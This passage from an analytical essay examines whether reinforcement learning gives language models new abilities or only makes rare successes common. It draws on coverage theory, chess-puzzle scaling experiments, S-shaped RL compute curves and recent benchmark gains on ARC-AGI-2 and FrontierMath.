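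On this evidence, RL mostly makes rare successes common, sometimes so common that the model has a new ability by any practical standard. It is much less clear that RL can produce a strategy with no precursor in the base model.

### Coverage, or what pretraining has to supply

If RL works by finding rare successes, a base model needs to make good answers likely enough to turn up. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, turn this into a theory of why prediction prepares a model for later training. They compare an answer's probability in the training text with its probability under the model:

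Cov_*N* = chance that (probability in the text / probability under the model) is at least *N*

The probability is taken over answers drawn from the text, so a low value means good coverage. Suppose the text always has the right comparison signs, and the model matches the text except that it gives each right sign a probability of 0.5. The ratio is then 32 for a program with five such signs and about a million for one with 20. At *N* = 1,000, the model covers the first program but not the second.

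Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for success when a developer samples about *N* answers and keeps the best. They say the link between coverage and RL is less well understood, though some coverage is probably necessary there too.

A model with a lower average loss can cover fewer answers. A model's divergence from the text over a whole answer is the average logarithm of the ratio. In one model, for example, the logarithm is 2 for every answer, so every ratio is about 7. In a second model, it is zero for 90% of answers and 14 for the other 10%, where the ratio is about 1.2 million. The second model has the lower average, 1.4, and so the lower loss, but at *N* = 1,000 it fails to cover a tenth of the answers, while the first model covers them all. In an experiment on paths through graphs, Chen and colleagues found that the divergence kept improving during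 training while coverage sometimes got worse.

Their main theorem is more favourable to prediction. It shows that next-token training can achieve good coverage from fewer examples than it needs for a low loss, and that the number needed for coverage needn't grow with the length of the answer. For example, an outcome that occurs once in 10,000 cases is probably missing from a sample of 1,000 training examples, so the model may give it a probability of zero. The model's expected loss is then infinite, but it leaves only 0.01% of cases uncovered.

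The theory offers no protection against the miss in that example, because coverage weights each answer by how often it appears in the text. A rare answer barely affects the measure, even if research depends on it. The theory assumes that the text contains good answers reasonably often. If 10% of the text's answers to a task are correct, a coverage failure of 1% can lower the success rate by up to 10 percentage points. If only 0.01% are correct, the failure rate must be well below 0.01% for the guarantee to be useful. Coverage explains why RL works well on school mathematics, but Amodei's concern still applies to rarely documented choices.

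### Prediction and RL together in chess

Chess allows a cleaner experiment because researchers can control all the training data and check every move. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict moves in human games on Lichess. They fine-tuned the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, then trained them with RL on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward of 1 if it found every move of the solution and 0 otherwise.

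Across 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, the share of puzzles solved on the first attempt roughly followed

*R* = *f*(*L*) + *g*(*N*, *T*) × (log₁₀ *C* − log₁₀ *C*_ref)

*L* is the pretraining loss, *N* the number of parameters, *T* the number of pretraining tokens and *C* the compute spent on RL. *C*_ref is a fixed reference amount of 10²⁰ operations. The first term is the score when *C* equals *C*_ref, which is higher for models with a lower pretraining loss. The second term gives the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, which is larger for models pretrained on more games and slightly larger for bigger models.

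Models with lower pretraining loss almost always scored higher after RL, with a rank correlation of −0.93 at the smallest RL budget considered and −0.99 at the largest. So more training on prediction raised the level a model reached with a given amount of RL and made further RL more productive. The formula is also consistent with OpenAI's figures, where models with equal pretraining loss differ widely in capability, because *C* can rise while *L* stays the same.

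This counts against a strong version of the first premise, since the average loss predicted success on difficult puzzles very well. But chess favours the average loss as a predictor, because every token in the training data describes a move, with no comments or variable names to dilute the average. Shen and colleagues therefore repeated part of the experiment on mathematics, with a 1-billion-parameter language model saved at 14 points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of pretraining. Again, checkpoints with lower loss did better after RL, and those with more pretraining improved faster.

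As the compute budget grew, the best runs spent a larger share of it on RL. For the 20-million-parameter chess model, that share rose from 5% to 32%. Using the fitted law to compare model sizes, the researchers estimated the best share at about 20% for the 50-million-parameter model and 28% for the 680-million-parameter one. The best amount of pretraining text stayed close to what the Chinchilla law recommends for the compute left after RL. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek's RL for R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. The chess figures come from far smaller models, so they can't show that DeepSeek used too little RL.

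With 16 attempts per puzzle, the results resembled Yue's. RL barely helped the larger models and sometimes made them slightly worse, and using the same compute for more pretraining could work better. Shen and colleagues found out why by comparing each model's move probabilities before and after RL. On easy puzzles, RL mainly raised the probability of correct moves that were already likely. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three. It also raised the probability of wrong moves that were already likely, again more often on hard puzzles.

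A model that gives a move a probability just below 5% would play it at least once in 16 attempts more than half the time, so that probability isn't close to zero. The comparison also starts from the fine-tuned model, not the base model. Still, RL sometimes changed which moves the model preferred, which turning down the sampling temperature can't do. The models also got better at considering more candidate moves, but not at looking further ahead, and they still struggled to work out continuations of more than five moves.

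### RL curves that level off

Amodei proposed RL as the remedy if prediction stalled, but RL can stall as well. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how its gains change with compute. For a fixed base model and set of training problems, they found that the success rate follows an S-shaped curve:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*_mid/*C*)^*B*)

*R*₀ is the starting success rate, *A* is the ceiling, *C* is the RL compute, *C*_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. With invented values of *R*₀ = 20%, *A* = 60% and *B* = 1, the model reaches 40% at *C*_mid, 56% at ten times that compute and 59.6% at a hundred times. More of the same RL could then add less than 0.4 percentage points.

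"The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" fitted a performance curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of an 8-billion-parameter model's training run and correctly predicted performance over the next 50,000. The paper's best method, ScaleRL, had a fitted ceiling of 61% on held-out mathematics problems. Other common methods had lower ceilings.

This is a plateau in capability, but changes to the RL setup or the base model can raise it. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Allowing longer answers and using larger batches of problems also raised it. A larger base model had a much higher ceiling and passed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. A developer who reached the ceiling could therefore go back and improve the base model. In that case, prediction and RL would each raise the other's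 plateau, at least for a while.

The ceiling is an extrapolation, like the floor in the Chinchilla law. Shen and colleagues used a straight line against the logarithm of compute because most of their runs were too short to reveal a ceiling. Cheng and colleagues fitted both a straight line and a curve with a ceiling to two runs, then continued training to nearly twice the compute. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on mathematics and programming bent towards a ceiling. Even on the straight line, each further gain of the same size takes ten times as much compute as the last.

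Larger models may not avoid this indefinitely. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that larger ones learned more efficiently from RL, but that this advantage showed signs of levelling off. All these curves measure success on problems with checkable answers, so they don't establish a ceiling for research that can't be graded automatically.

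### Two benchmarks that looked like barriers

Models have scored above 90% on two benchmarks where low scores once looked like evidence of a barrier. ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles in which a model has to work out a rule from a few coloured grids. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on it in May 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% in July 2026. On the hardest level of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of research-level mathematics problems, the best score was about 5% in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. Epoch corrected the problem set in between, so those two scores aren't strictly comparable, but corrections can't plausibly explain a rise of that size.

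The early scores did not prove that these systems could never solve such problems. But the records are weak evidence about what prediction can do by itself. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell between o3 and GPT-6 Astra, but RL and more computation per answer can also raise scores. Both benchmarks also suit RL because a program can check their answers.

The gains could have come from better pretraining, which would make correct solutions common enough for RL to find. They could also have come from RL applied to much the same base model, or from longer reasoning, which would let the model try several approaches and discard the bad ones. To separate these causes, a developer would have to apply the RL of 2026 to a base model from 2025 and compare the result with a current system, holding the length of reasoning fixed. Giving both base models thousands of attempts at the same problems would also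 show how many each could solve before RL.
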